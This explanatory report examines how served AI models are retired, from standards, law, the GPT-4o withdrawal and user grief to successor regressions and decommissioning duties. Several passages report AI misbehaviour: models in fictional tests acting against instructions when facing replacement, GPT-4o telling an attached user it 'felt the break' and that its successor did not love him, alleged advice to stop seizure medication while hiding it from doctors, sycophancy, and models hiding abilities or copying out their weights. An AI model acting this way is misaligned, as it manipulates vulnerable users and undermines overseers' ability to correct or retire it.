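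The international standards bodies ISO and IEC also include retirement in the AI lifecycle. ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), which defines the field's terms, makes retirement the last stage. ISO/IEC 5338 (2023) adapts established software engineering processes, including disposal, to AI. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for managing AI within an organisation, and outside auditors can certify that a company meets them. All three are voluntary in the same sense as IEC 61508, and none sets a notice period. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 would probably not cover large language models used for safety functions.

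The European Union's AI Act (2024) is binding and requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. They must also protect the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, against theft and attack. The Act does not require developers to warn customers before retiring a general-purpose model, to keep the model running or to keep its weights.

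A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed. A signatory that departs from the code must still satisfy the Act by other means.

Two of its provisions matter after retirement. Signatories keep a model's documentation for ten years after putting the model on the market. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September 2025, that means until September 2035, almost nine years after its retirement date. The rule covers only the documentation, so a developer could delete the weights and still comply.

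The other provision requires signatories to protect the weights of models with systemic risk until they publish or securely delete them, so Anthropic must still guard a retired model it has kept. The code exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. As downloadable models improve, more retired models will be exempt, and their developers will be free to decide how carefully to guard them.

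## What harm can follow when a served AI model is withdrawn?

The rules for retiring AI models deal mainly with notice periods, documents and the security of weights, and hardly mention the people who were using the model. A withdrawal can make products built on the model work worse, which is the harm researchers have measured most carefully. It can also distress people who have become attached to the model. This distress is well documented, but nobody seems to have measured its effect on people's health. Some models have also misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, though almost all of this evidence comes from fictional scenarios.

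### GPT-4o, removed twice

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. It stayed the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Many users liked its warm, chatty style, and some came to treat it as a friend or partner.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "plenty of notice" before any later retirement, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026).

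Customers who chose the restored model did not always get its answers. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a conversation about a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had selected.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It said it had restored the model because some users needed more time to move work such as brainstorming and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. It also said that newer models were now warmer and offered more ways to adjust their style, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

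That 0.1% is 100,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT in a day. If OpenAI counted all users, the share was higher among paying customers, because only they had regained access to GPT-4o.

Fifteen days was short even compared with the notice OpenAI gave later. In May 2026, it gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' for o3, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

Business customers and developers had other dates:

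| End date | What ended |
|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
| 17 February 2026 | the API name for the version that ChatGPT used |
| 3 April 2026 | GPT-4o inside custom assistants built by business and education customers |
| 23 October 2026 (scheduled) | the oldest API version, from May 2024 |
| 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | the API versions from August and November 2024 |

Developers had about three months to prepare for the February deadline, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. Wu points out that OpenAI never released a fixed, dated copy of the later GPT-4o used in ChatGPT, so someone who moved to the API on 13 February to keep a familiar companion could use that version for only four more days. After that, the newest version left was from November 2024.

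### What the protesters said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) is a peer-reviewed study of the first protest. Lai collected 1,482 English posts from X that used the hashtag between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read them all and marked which of ten themes each contained. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, about 13% described depending on it for work, and 6.3% did both. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the ten themes.

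Users who were attached to GPT-4o often described its withdrawal as a death. One had named the model Rui and wrote that without GPT-4o it was no longer him. Another wished for a chance to say goodbye. In a work-related post, one user described the withdrawal as losing a partner in a creative business without warning.

Lai also looked at how people reacted to having no choice. Of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice, 27.7% used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the others. In the 31 posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6%, but that is only 16 posts, and Lai treats the result as suggestive. Expressions of grief were about equally common whether or not a post mentioned choice. If the pattern holds, letting users keep the old model for a while might reduce their anger about fairness, but it would only postpone their grief.

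Wu's preprint covers a longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and includes the final retirement. It draws on 61,846 original posts by 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Wu had GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, sort the posts according to a written set of definitions. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o:

- 37% cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship.
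- 31% cited its style or the quality of its answers.
- 29% cited users' rights.
- 28% said that nothing else was an adequate substitute.

A post could count under two reasons. Only 2.3% of the posts that Wu could classify were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another company's model. Lai also found few accounts of moving, and suggests that people who saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o did not believe it could move to another model.

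Wu has only partly checked the sorting. Five AI models and one human coded the reasons in the same 200 posts. Their agreement on the main categories was between 0.61 and 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wu has not yet run the same checks on the users' demands or the themes of their posts.

Both studies count posts by people who chose to protest in public, and a few busy accounts can strongly affect the results. The accounts in Wu's study posted about ten times each on average. The results therefore can't show how most users of GPT-4o felt, and neither study examined anyone's health. *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'* (Small, 2026) reports that a petition to save the model gathered over 21,000 signatures, and that a woman told the BBC she wept over the loss of her AI husband. Some people were clearly distressed, but there is no good estimate of how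 many were affected or how long the distress lasted.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the protest. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of several GPT models, suggests understanding it as grief over a lost attachment and "not a rational assessment of capability loss". Attachment was the most common reason people gave in Wu's sample, and Lai found about twice as many posts about attachment as about work. But the people who had built their work around GPT-4o were complaining about lost capability, and tests of successor models show that such complaints can be correct. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which compares Japanese and English comments on the switch to GPT-5, quotes both kinds of complaint, from a Japanese commenter who had cried all morning and an English-speaking one who found the new model weaker at reasoning.

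The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). A supporter had just proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights but keep the training data and methods secret. OpenAI would then not have to keep running the model, but it would lose any control over how people used it, which matters because of the lawsuits.

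### The harm alleged from keeping the model

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering and agreeable. Harrison Dupré's *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* reports that by January 2026 nearly a dozen lawsuits claimed GPT-4o had pushed users into delusions, self-harm or suicide. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, filed one of them. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death and blames misuse of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

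Austin Gordon, 40, had become deeply attached to GPT-4o. His family's lawsuit says that he stopped using ChatGPT for several days when GPT-5 replaced it, and returned, relieved, when OpenAI restored the old model. He later died by suicide. The family blames his conversations with GPT-4o, including some after its return. If their account is correct, restoring GPT-4o, which comforted many of the people who had protested its withdrawal, also put Gordon back in contact with the model that harmed him.

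Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, died on or about 12 February 2026, the day before GPT-4o left ChatGPT. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October. They allege that in January GPT-4o gave her a plan to stop her medication within about 25 days and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. It also said newer models recognise urgent situations better, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026).

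Eight state attorneys general filed their own suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). Their complaints allege a range of illegal conduct and concern much more than one model. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, the families' cases are before a court in San Francisco, which has yet to decide whether the law can hold the developer responsible.

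These are allegations, and each lawsuit presents conversations selected by one side. Even if every family is right about its own case, the suits can't show how often GPT-4o harmed people, or whether a newer model would have done better with the same person. They do show why a long notice period is not always safer. Notice gives people time to adjust, but during that time people the model is harming can keep using it.

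OpenAI's announcement of the retirement did not mention the lawsuits. The company also did not treat GPT-4o as too dangerous to serve at all, since developers could keep using versions of it for another eleven months. Continuing developer access may be defensible, because most of the people in the lawsuits were talking to ChatGPT directly. But developers can build companion apps on the API, and the users of those apps may be just as vulnerable.

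### Running the same prompts on a successor

A company that builds a product on a served model writes *prompts*, the instructions its software sends with each request. When the provider retires the model, the company usually sends the same prompts to the successor, which may do some of the company's tasks worse even if its average score on public tests is higher.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured this for three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. (This is Wenjing Wu, not the Yiwen Wu who studied the #keep4o posts.) They asked each model 900 questions from three public tests, 50 times per question, for a total of 135,000 answers. From one model to the next, they changed only the model name in the requests.

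A model may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, so the researchers compared success rates. They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the difference passed a statistical test. To check the method, they shuffled the labels 1,000 times so that any difference between the models was due to chance. In at least 95% of these trials, no question appeared to have changed.

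| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | specialist knowledge | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | hard mathematics | +7.3 points | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | following instructions | +1.9 points | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | specialist knowledge | +1.4 points | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | hard mathematics | −4.1 points | 9.0% | 15.0% |
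| | following instructions | −3.9 points | 6.7% | 13.3% |

In every row, some prompts got worse, even where the average rose. In the third row, 34 of the 300 prompts improved and 25 got worse, so a customer who saw only the 1.9-point rise would not know that any had got worse.

The 3.9-point fall in the last row is almost entirely due to formatting. It was measured with a strict checker that failed any answer that did not follow the instructions exactly. With a looser checker that allowed small differences in layout, the score fell by only 0.04 points. Someone reading the answer on a screen might not notice the difference, but a program that expects an exact format could stop working.

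The figures probably overstate the change in an ordinary product. Xu and Wu picked tests on which the models sometimes succeed and sometimes fail, because a question that every model always gets right can't reveal a difference. On several better-known tests, only 7% to 27% of the sampled questions had such mixed results. The three models also come from one company, and other companies' upgrades may have different effects.

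*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) compared three versions of GPT-4o with each other, and likewise three versions of Meta's Llama 3. Most updates left results stable or improved them, but 22.9% of cases got worse. Large losses were nearly twice as common for requirements the prompt left unstated. For instance, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 14% less likely than the May version to mention customer support information when nobody had asked for it.

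Customers tend not to write down what a model already does without being told. The factory's prompt may never have asked the model to name the valve the attendant should check, because the old model always named it. A successor that follows the written instructions more faithfully can omit the name.

OpenAI warned developers of this effect when it released GPT-4.1. Its guide, quoted in *Prompt Migration* (2025), explains that the model follows instructions more closely and infers fewer unwritten rules, so older prompts may not work right away. The paper describes how the makers of Tursio, a search product for companies, rewrote their prompts and built tests for future model changes.

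The form of the prompt also affects how many correct judgments are lost in an update. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined models that judge whether a search result answers a query. In nearly every family of models, a prompt that made the model work through a list of criteria lost more of its earlier correct judgments after an update than a simpler prompt did. The researchers suspect that a small change at one step can alter the final verdict. Losses shrank as a model went through small revisions, but were severe after major overhauls. The researchers reject the common assumption that a new version is a "drop-in" replacement.

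Customers could save work if they could predict which prompts a new model will handle worse and test only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for such predictors in several families of downloadable models and found none that worked in every case. A measure that predicted well for one pair of models on programming tasks was much weaker for another pair.

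The customer therefore has to test everything that matters, and test it more than once. Suppose the old model explains a certain alarm correctly 95% of the time and its successor only 70% of the time. If the factory tries the successor once, it will probably see a correct explanation and approve the change. The chance of seeing only correct explanations falls quickly with more attempts:

one attempt: 0.7

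ten attempts: 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

Xu and Wu cite earlier research on small downloadable models, and it found the same problem in practice. Comparing one answer per question missed 42% of the real changes and wrongly reported a change for 25% of the questions where there was none. With 200 kinds of alarm and ten attempts each, the factory would need someone to judge 2,000 explanations. That is a lot of work to finish within 60 days, and impossible if the provider redirects the requests before the factory notices the announcement.

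### Whether anyone has been injured

There appears to be no public record of a provider causing an injury or the failure of a protective system by retiring an AI model. The lawsuits over GPT-4o concern what the model said while it was running. The studies of successor models measured wrong answers to test questions, and none followed a product whose users came to harm. So far, the physical danger from a retirement is a reasonable inference, because researchers have shown separately that successors do some tasks worse and that people use served models for tasks that affect safety.

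The lack of cases is only weakly reassuring, because such an injury would be hard to recognise. If the factory's attendant misread an alarm after a change of model, investigators would at first attribute the injury to the attendant's mistake or a poor explanation. To link it to the change, they would have to know that the model had changed and run the old one to see whether it would have done better, but by then the provider would have retired it. Nobody collects defect reports about served models as type certificate holders do for aircraft.

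Harm is hardest to trace when the successor works almost as well as the old model. This case combines an unnoticed fault with someone who relies on the model without the owner's knowledge, and both are among the causes of accidents with older systems.

### Models that face their own replacement

In Anthropic's tests, which used fictional scenarios, some models acted against their instructions when they faced replacement. This is one of the company's reasons for handling retirement with care.

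The tests are evidence of what a model can do, but only weak evidence of what happens in an actual retirement. They use invented situations with limited options, and a model may behave differently if it takes a scenario for fiction. Nobody has publicly reported a served model interfering with its own retirement. A model that only answers messages has little means of doing so, because engineers can stop sending it requests without its cooperation. A model that works as an agent inside its developer's systems, with access to files and servers, is a greater concern.

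Anthropic's promise to keep old weights is an inexpensive precaution, but it may not help. The promise can affect a model's behaviour only if it appears in the model's training data or in a conversation, and even then it may have no effect.

A model can also affect its own retirement through the people who use it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. The researcher regarded the attachment itself as a safety problem. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon was blunter in November 2025. According to Wu, he called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon, in a post he later deleted.

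After OpenAI restored GPT-4o, Gordon told it that he had felt a loss, according to transcripts in the Gordon lawsuit. It replied that it too had "felt the break", and that GPT-5 did not love him the way it did. The model may have been taking up the feelings Gordon had just expressed, as models that tend to agree with people readily do, rather than trying to protect itself. The effect on an attached user could be much the same either way. A developer deciding whether to bring a model back therefore has to judge how much of users' protest reflects the model's usefulness, and how much reflects what the model has told them about itself.

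## Which decommissioning duties carry over to served AI models?

Most of the older industries' duties carry over to served AI models, but few carry over unchanged. A factory owner controls both the boiler and the safety trip that guards it. With a served model, the provider decides when the model stops, while a factory, hospital or pharmacy runs the activity that could hurt someone, so neither has all the facts needed to judge safety.

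Nobody appears to have published a duty-by-duty comparison. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) comes closest. It applies safety engineering to the most capable AI systems and discusses *safety cases*, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. In older industries, engineers maintain a safety case from development to decommissioning. Feakins and colleagues find that AI researchers have written mostly about the decision to release a model. Their worked example covers deception and dangerous capabilities but not retirement.

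In *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) treat decommissioning as a separate stage, one of 32, and found that few earlier frameworks did. They name three dangers: someone may extract data from old weights, forgotten access keys may still work, and an attacker may claim a retired model's name. None of these dangers involves the people who relied on the model for protection.

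The verdicts in the table are therefore original reasoning, and so are the arguments for them, except where they name a source.

| Duty | Who would hold it | Does it carry over? | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact analysis | firm using the model, with facts from the provider | in changed form | two companies each supply part of one study |
| Adjacent systems | provider and cloud platform for their accounts, firm for its own customers | in changed form | notice passed down a chain of companies |
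| Authorised request | provider | in changed form | grounds for postponement, published in advance |
| Protection during the change | firm, with an overlap from the provider | as it stands | both models run side by side |
| Shutdown plan | provider, cloud platform and firm, each for its own part | as it stands | a date for every model name, platform and key |
| Records | firm for its decisions, provider for the model | in changed form | evidence collected before the model stops |
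| Named holder with continuing duties | provider | in changed form | full duties until the last platform stops, then fewer |
| Money set aside early | nobody | fails | ordinary budgets are enough, with one small exception |
| Custody of what remains | provider, and any platform with copies | as it stands | guarding the weights |
| Final release from control | provider, with an outside check | in changed form | deletion, publication or loss of any special danger |

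### A pharmacy tool and its successor

This example uses invented numbers. A firm runs a chain of pharmacies and has built a tool on a served model. The tool reads each order before a pharmacist fills it and warns of dangerous doses or combinations of drugs. The pharmacies receive 2,000 dangerous orders a year, and the model misses 5% of them. Pharmacists act on every warning and also check the orders themselves, but they miss a fifth of what the model misses:

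harmful orders reaching patients = dangerous orders × model's miss rate × pharmacists' miss rate

2,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 20 a year

The provider then retires the model and recommends a successor that misses 10%:

2,000 × 0.10 × 0.2 = 40 a year

The harm doubles even if the successor has a higher average score on public tests. If the firm accepts at most 25 harmful orders a year, it needs a model that misses no more than 6.25%.

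Having no working model would be worse still. If pharmacists without a model missed a fifth of dangerous orders, 400 harmful orders would get through each year, or about 33 a month, compared with fewer than two a month with the old model. One month without a model would add about 32 harmful orders, more than the successor adds in a year. Pharmacists will probably check more carefully if they know the model is down, but not if it fails silently, for instance because the software treats an error message as "no problem found".

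Such outages are common in ordinary software. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that moved a program off a retired model and compared their dates with the providers' announcements. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, and only 27% of the late ones came within a month of it. About 8% of the genuine changes that reviewers examined involved a silent failure, such as a dog breed identifier that had started to answer "Golden Retriever" every time.

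Reviewers classed 40% of the late changes as repairs and 45% as planned work with no mention of a fault, so a late change doesn't always mean a broken product. A pharmacy firm may also be more careful than the average open-source project. But Kim found no sign that popular projects did better, or that projects affected by an earlier retirement moved before the next deadline.

### What each company knows

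| Fact | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Number of dangerous orders a year | pharmacy firm |
| How often pharmacists catch the model's misses | pharmacy firm |
| How many harmful orders are tolerable | pharmacy firm |
| Each model's miss rate on the firm's own orders | pharmacy firm, if it tests while both models run |
| How the successor's training and safeguards differ | provider |
| Whether the retirement date can move | provider |
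| Which accounts still send requests to the old model | provider, or the cloud platform that serves it |
| Whether anyone will keep the weights | provider |

Only the firm can calculate the 20 and the 40. The provider may be able to read the requests, depending on the contract, but it can't tell which orders were dangerous or what the pharmacist did next. The firm's records contain the 1,900 dangerous orders that the model caught and the 80 that pharmacists caught after it, but the remaining 20 are discovered only if a patient falls ill and somebody traces the cause.

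The firm needs information from the provider because it can't test for a problem it has no reason to suspect. *Silent Updates* (2026) lists questions for auditing providers' disclosures, including whether a provider describes safety-relevant differences between versions, such as changes in refusal rates and blocked topics. A successor that refuses more often to discuss lethal doses may be safer for the public but worse for the pharmacy. If the provider disclosed this change, the firm would know to test questions about overdoses first.

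The European Union's AI Act adds to the imbalance. According to Batzolis and colleagues, once a system is in use, the firm that deploys it becomes accountable for human oversight and logging, although it typically can't see the decisions that shaped the model.

### Impact analysis, adjacent systems and permission

The part of an impact analysis that falls to the firm using the model resembles what clause 7.17 of IEC 61508 requires of a boiler's owner. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint did something similar. Its question-answering service handles 5.3 million chats a month and ran on Claude 3 Haiku, which was approaching retirement. Verint used the old model as the baseline for comparing possible replacements. It tested the replacements on public questions and its own questions, and three people graded a sample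 of answers to check how reliable automatic scoring was.

Verint's criteria for choosing a model came from its business, so no provider could have made the choice for it. Verint preferred "I don't know" to a confident wrong answer. It rejected two models that couldn't keep to the required output format and another that was too slow. It also passed over the most accurate candidate, which cost more and was unavailable in some of the regions Verint serves.

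The pharmacy firm would need to test the successor on many more dangerous orders than it might expect. It expects the old model to miss one in 20. A successor that misses 10% would still have a 39% chance of missing one or none in a test of 20 orders. In a test of 200, its chance of missing ten or fewer, the number expected from the old model, falls below 1%. The firm has nearly 2,000 suitable orders a year on file, but it can compare the models fairly only while both are available, so it would have to finish the comparison before the provider retires the old one.

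The duty to consider adjacent systems changes more, because a provider can see only its own accounts, while a boiler's owner can follow the gas pipe to see what it feeds. The pharmacy firm may reach the model through a cloud platform and sell its tool to other pharmacies, so each company has to pass the notice on to the next. Several developers in Kim's sample learned of a retirement only from an error message, and an email goes unread if the contractor who opened the account has left. Kim suggests putting a warning in the model's responses so that the notice reaches the running software.

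Longer notice probably also helps. About 89% of changes away from Anthropic's models came late, after notices of 60 to 114 days, compared with about 13% for OpenAI's Assistants API, a set of tools for building assistants that closed after a year's notice. In Kim's statistical model, doubling the notice cuts the odds of a late change by roughly 60 to 65%. The Anthropic and Assistants API figures aren't fully comparable, because leaving the API meant rewriting code, which encourages planning. Despite six months' notice, 97% of changes away from an OpenAI image-reading model came late. A firm date seems to matter too. Google moved the shutdown of Gemini 2.0 Flash by two months, and developers left it gradually, with no rush before either date.

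The requirement to get permission is the hardest duty in this group to transfer to served models. The pharmacy firm can decline to use the successor, but it can't stop the provider from retiring the old model. Lundteigen describes the main purpose of managing a change to a safety system as revealing any reason why the change should not be made. Finding such a reason is useless unless someone who learns of it can stop the change. The provider therefore has to be responsible for the authorised request, in a form that suits a company with thousands of customers.

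A provider could publish its grounds for postponing a model's retirement in advance. One might be that a customer has shown, with test results, that no available replacement meets the customer's safety limit. A cap of perhaps 90 days would stop one customer from keeping a model in service indefinitely. This policy is weaker than clause 7.17, under which the analysis can block the removal altogether. A stronger rule would let any customer with a safety-related use dictate which models the provider runs.

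### Changing over, and keeping evidence

Protection during the change applies as it stands. For a few weeks the pharmacy firm can send every order to both models and warn the pharmacist if either objects. If the models' misses are independent, they both miss only 0.5% of dangerous orders:

2,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.2 = 2 a year

The two models' mistakes are probably not independent, since similar training tends to produce similar mistakes. If the successor misses everything the old model misses and more, the figure stays at 20. Either way, patients are no worse off than before. Running both models costs more and produces more false alarms, which pharmacists may start to ignore if the overlap goes on too long.

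An overlap between the old and new models is possible only if the provider keeps the old one available under its own name. With an automatic redirect, the firm gets the successor whichever name it calls. Providers should therefore let firms that use a model for safety choose to receive an error instead of a redirect, provided that their software displays the error clearly and a second pharmacist checks orders until the tool works again.

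The shutdown plan also carries over unchanged, with separate parts for the provider, the cloud platform and the firm. The provider lists each name and alias, what happens to requests after the shutdown date, and how it will stop anyone else from taking over the name. A cloud platform does the same for its own service. The firm lists every place where its software calls the model and cancels access keys it no longer needs. The firm's list takes some care to compile. In Kim's sample, 94% of the changes touched the program's source code, which Kim takes to mean that developers had written the model's name directly into it, and 26% had to alter the name in three or more files. A missed file would still call the retired model, much as Knight Capital's eighth server still ran old code.

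Record-keeping needs a different approach for AI models. A boiler's file stays useful after the boiler is gone, but a log of a model's answers doesn't show what the model would have done with a slightly different input. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, point out that the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep certain documents for ten years and logs under their control for at least six months. Neither rule requires them to keep the model available. In a sample of 22 retirements, the median model had lasted about 16 months.

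Suppose a patient dies and, three years later, investigators ask whether the tool would have caught the error if the order had given the patient's weight. Testing the successor model wouldn't answer that, because it may decide differently. Ku and Siddiqui compared decisions on 50 approve-or-decline cases by a model on the hosting service Groq and the replacement Groq recommended. The replacement reversed 19 decisions (38%), and approvals fell from 23 to 6. The 38% is a rough figure because they paired existing results after the fact and the two models ran with different settings. But when a single model answered the same case three times, its decision varied in only about 2% of cases, so chance explains little of the difference.

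The firm therefore has to store each order with the exact model version, the platform, the settings, the instructions, the answer and the pharmacist's decision. It should also run variations of its most serious cases through the old model while it is still available. Ku and Siddiqui propose a standard package of such evidence for decisions that someone may later have to review.

### Who stays responsible, and who pays

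The holder of a type certificate keeps its duties while any aircraft of the type may fly. A model's provider is the natural equivalent, because it alone could notice that pharmacies, hospitals and care homes were all reporting the same kind of missed warning. Its duties should last until the final platform stops serving the model, which may be well after the provider's own service ends. Ku and Siddiqui record, for example, that on 19 February 2026 Anthropic ended Claude Sonnet 3.7 on its own services, while Google's cloud had a later end date.

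After that, the resemblance to aviation weakens, because no copy is in use and there is nothing to inspect or repair. The provider still has to answer investigators and guard the weights, and somebody has to take over both tasks if the company closes. The provider could name a custodian in advance, much as EASA checks that a new certificate holder has the data and the competence to take over.

Setting money aside early is the one duty that doesn't carry over. A closed reactor earns nothing and needs expensive work for decades, whereas a retired model's servers go straight to other paying uses. Storing a very large model costs a few hundred dollars a year. Even if guarding it cost a hundred times as much, a provider could pay for this from current income. The exception is insolvency, when there may be no income, but a small prepaid sum for the custodian would cover that.

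The firm doesn't need a fund for its own costs, because they recur so often. Casey and colleagues report that Verint is forced to change the model behind its products roughly every 12 months. A firm that can't afford to test a replacement every year should probably not build a safety tool on a served model.

The duty of custody carries over almost unchanged. Like spent fuel, model weights remain after the service ends, and someone has to protect them from theft. Anthropic covers the protection of model weights in the framework it uses to comply with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. A cloud platform with its own copy of the weights has the same duty until it deletes the copy. So does a platform that stores customers' fine-tuned versions, which may outlast the original model by a year.

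A nuclear operator gives up control of a site after a survey shows that the remaining radiation is below a limit. No equivalent measurement exists for model weights. The nearest thing is in the EU's code of practice, which has an exemption for models less capable than one that anybody can download, but the developer makes that comparison itself. The duty could carry over if an outside body confirmed either that the comparison was sound or that the developer had deleted every copy of the weights.

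### Objections to the transfer

A general model has no assigned safety function, so IEC 61508, a standard for safety-related systems, seems not to apply to it. Lundteigen goes further and reads the 2010 edition as not permitting AI at all. That edition requires safety software to have a correct specification and predictable behaviour, among other things, but an AI system's specification exists only implicitly, in its training data.

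This prevents the pharmacy firm from claiming a SIL for its tool, but removing the tool could still cause harm, since 2,000 dangerous orders arrive each year. The firm gave the tool a safety function when it told its pharmacists to use it, and the IEC includes decision-support tools among its examples of safety-related systems. Researchers who analyse hazards in AI products also look at the system around the model. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) argues that safety work on the model alone is important but insufficient, and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) traces hazards to events and interactions in that wider system.

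The objection is right about the provider, which did not assign the model its role. The firm is therefore responsible for the hazard analysis, and the provider owes the firm the information and time needed to do it. If a provider sells a model specifically for checking prescriptions, it has helped to assign the role and should take on more of the analysis.

Providers also can't see most uses of their models, and making them read customers' requests to find out would be unreasonable and bad for privacy. They could instead let account holders mark a use as safety-related and name a contact, who would get earlier notice and a longer overlap. Some firms won't report such uses because they fear extra conditions or liability, and others won't realise that their use affects safety.

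Short trial outages could reveal some of the unknown dependants. Software companies sometimes switch off an old service for an hour or so before closing it, so that programs which still depend on it fail while the company can easily restore it. A model provider would have to announce each trial and exempt the declared safety users, since an hour's failure in a pharmacy is itself a hazard. Some dependants will remain unknown whatever the provider does, as BT found with telecare alarms. This is a reason to give everyone long notice, though no duty on the provider can remove the risk entirely.

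The third objection is that retiring a model, unlike demolishing a boiler, is easy to reverse as long as somebody keeps the weights. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days in August 2025. Anthropic likewise presents its promise to keep weights as a way to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors".

Being able to restore a retired model makes retiring it less serious, and is one reason served models don't need a decommissioning fund. But the pharmacy firm can't restore the model itself, and a provider that can may not have promised to. Restoring the model also doesn't help patients who have already taken the wrong drug. And restoring a model gets harder with time, as restarting Palisades did, because engineers replace the chips and software the model ran on.

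A provider could turn this objection into a safeguard by promising that, for the first three months after retirement, it will restore a model within a day for any declared safety user. In the pharmacy example, a one-day outage lets through about one harmful order, and a one-month outage lets through about 33. A provider that made this promise could reasonably ask for a lighter impact analysis.

### Keeping or deleting the weights

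Restoring a retired model requires its weights. Some investigations do too, because an expert may need to run the old model again to find out why the tool missed an order. In *On model weight preservation*, Haggstrom, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks most readers would find that Anthropic's four reasons for keeping weights together make a considerable case.

However, he rejects one of the four, the hope that models will behave better if retirement is less final. He argues that if people adopt a policy because the opposite might provoke an AI into doing something dangerous, they should not have developed and deployed that AI. This is a good argument about what to build next, but it is less useful to a developer that has already released such a model, for whom keeping a file is an inexpensive precaution.

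Haggstrom argues for deletion because tests before release can miss what a model can do. A capable model may hide its abilities, and users have kept discovering new ones for months after release. Suppose a developer learns that a model already in use can help to build biological weapons. Switching it off stops its use through the provider, but a thief could steal the stored weights, or the model or a related one could copy them out. Haggstrom concludes that in that case Anthropic should break its promise to keep weights. He thinks such a case is plausible, and that Anthropic therefore should not have made the promise.

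A small risk of theft also adds up over the years. If, for illustration, the risk were 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 0.3% over three years and 3% over 30. For most models only the early years matter, because a thief gains little from a model that is no better than a free download. Deletion also protects less if the developer keeps a newer, more capable model on the same computers, since a thief who got in would take that one. Deletion matters most for a model with a dangerous ability that its successors lack, or for weights from which someone could extract personal data.

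Once a developer publishes a model's weights for download, nobody can withdraw them. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores developers on disclosure, therefore treats such models as having no risk of deprecation.

As a compromise for dangerous models, a commenter on Haggstrom's post suggested storing the weights in a high-security facility with no network connection, where safety researchers could study them, and perhaps setting a date for permanent deletion. Offline storage makes it much harder for someone to steal the weights over a network or for the model to escape. It would be too slow if a pharmacy needed its tool restored within a day, but quick enough for an investigation that takes months. For ordinary models, a developer could keep the weights ready for use during the first months after retirement and then move them offline.

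Clause 7.17's rule that permission must depend on an impact analysis suits deletion of the last copy better than retirement, because deleting the last copy is irreversible. The analysis would have to establish whether the model is still needed for any investigation or lawsuit. It would also have to list every copy, including backups and copies on cloud platforms, because a thief can steal any copy the developer misses, while the developer may believe the model no longer exists.
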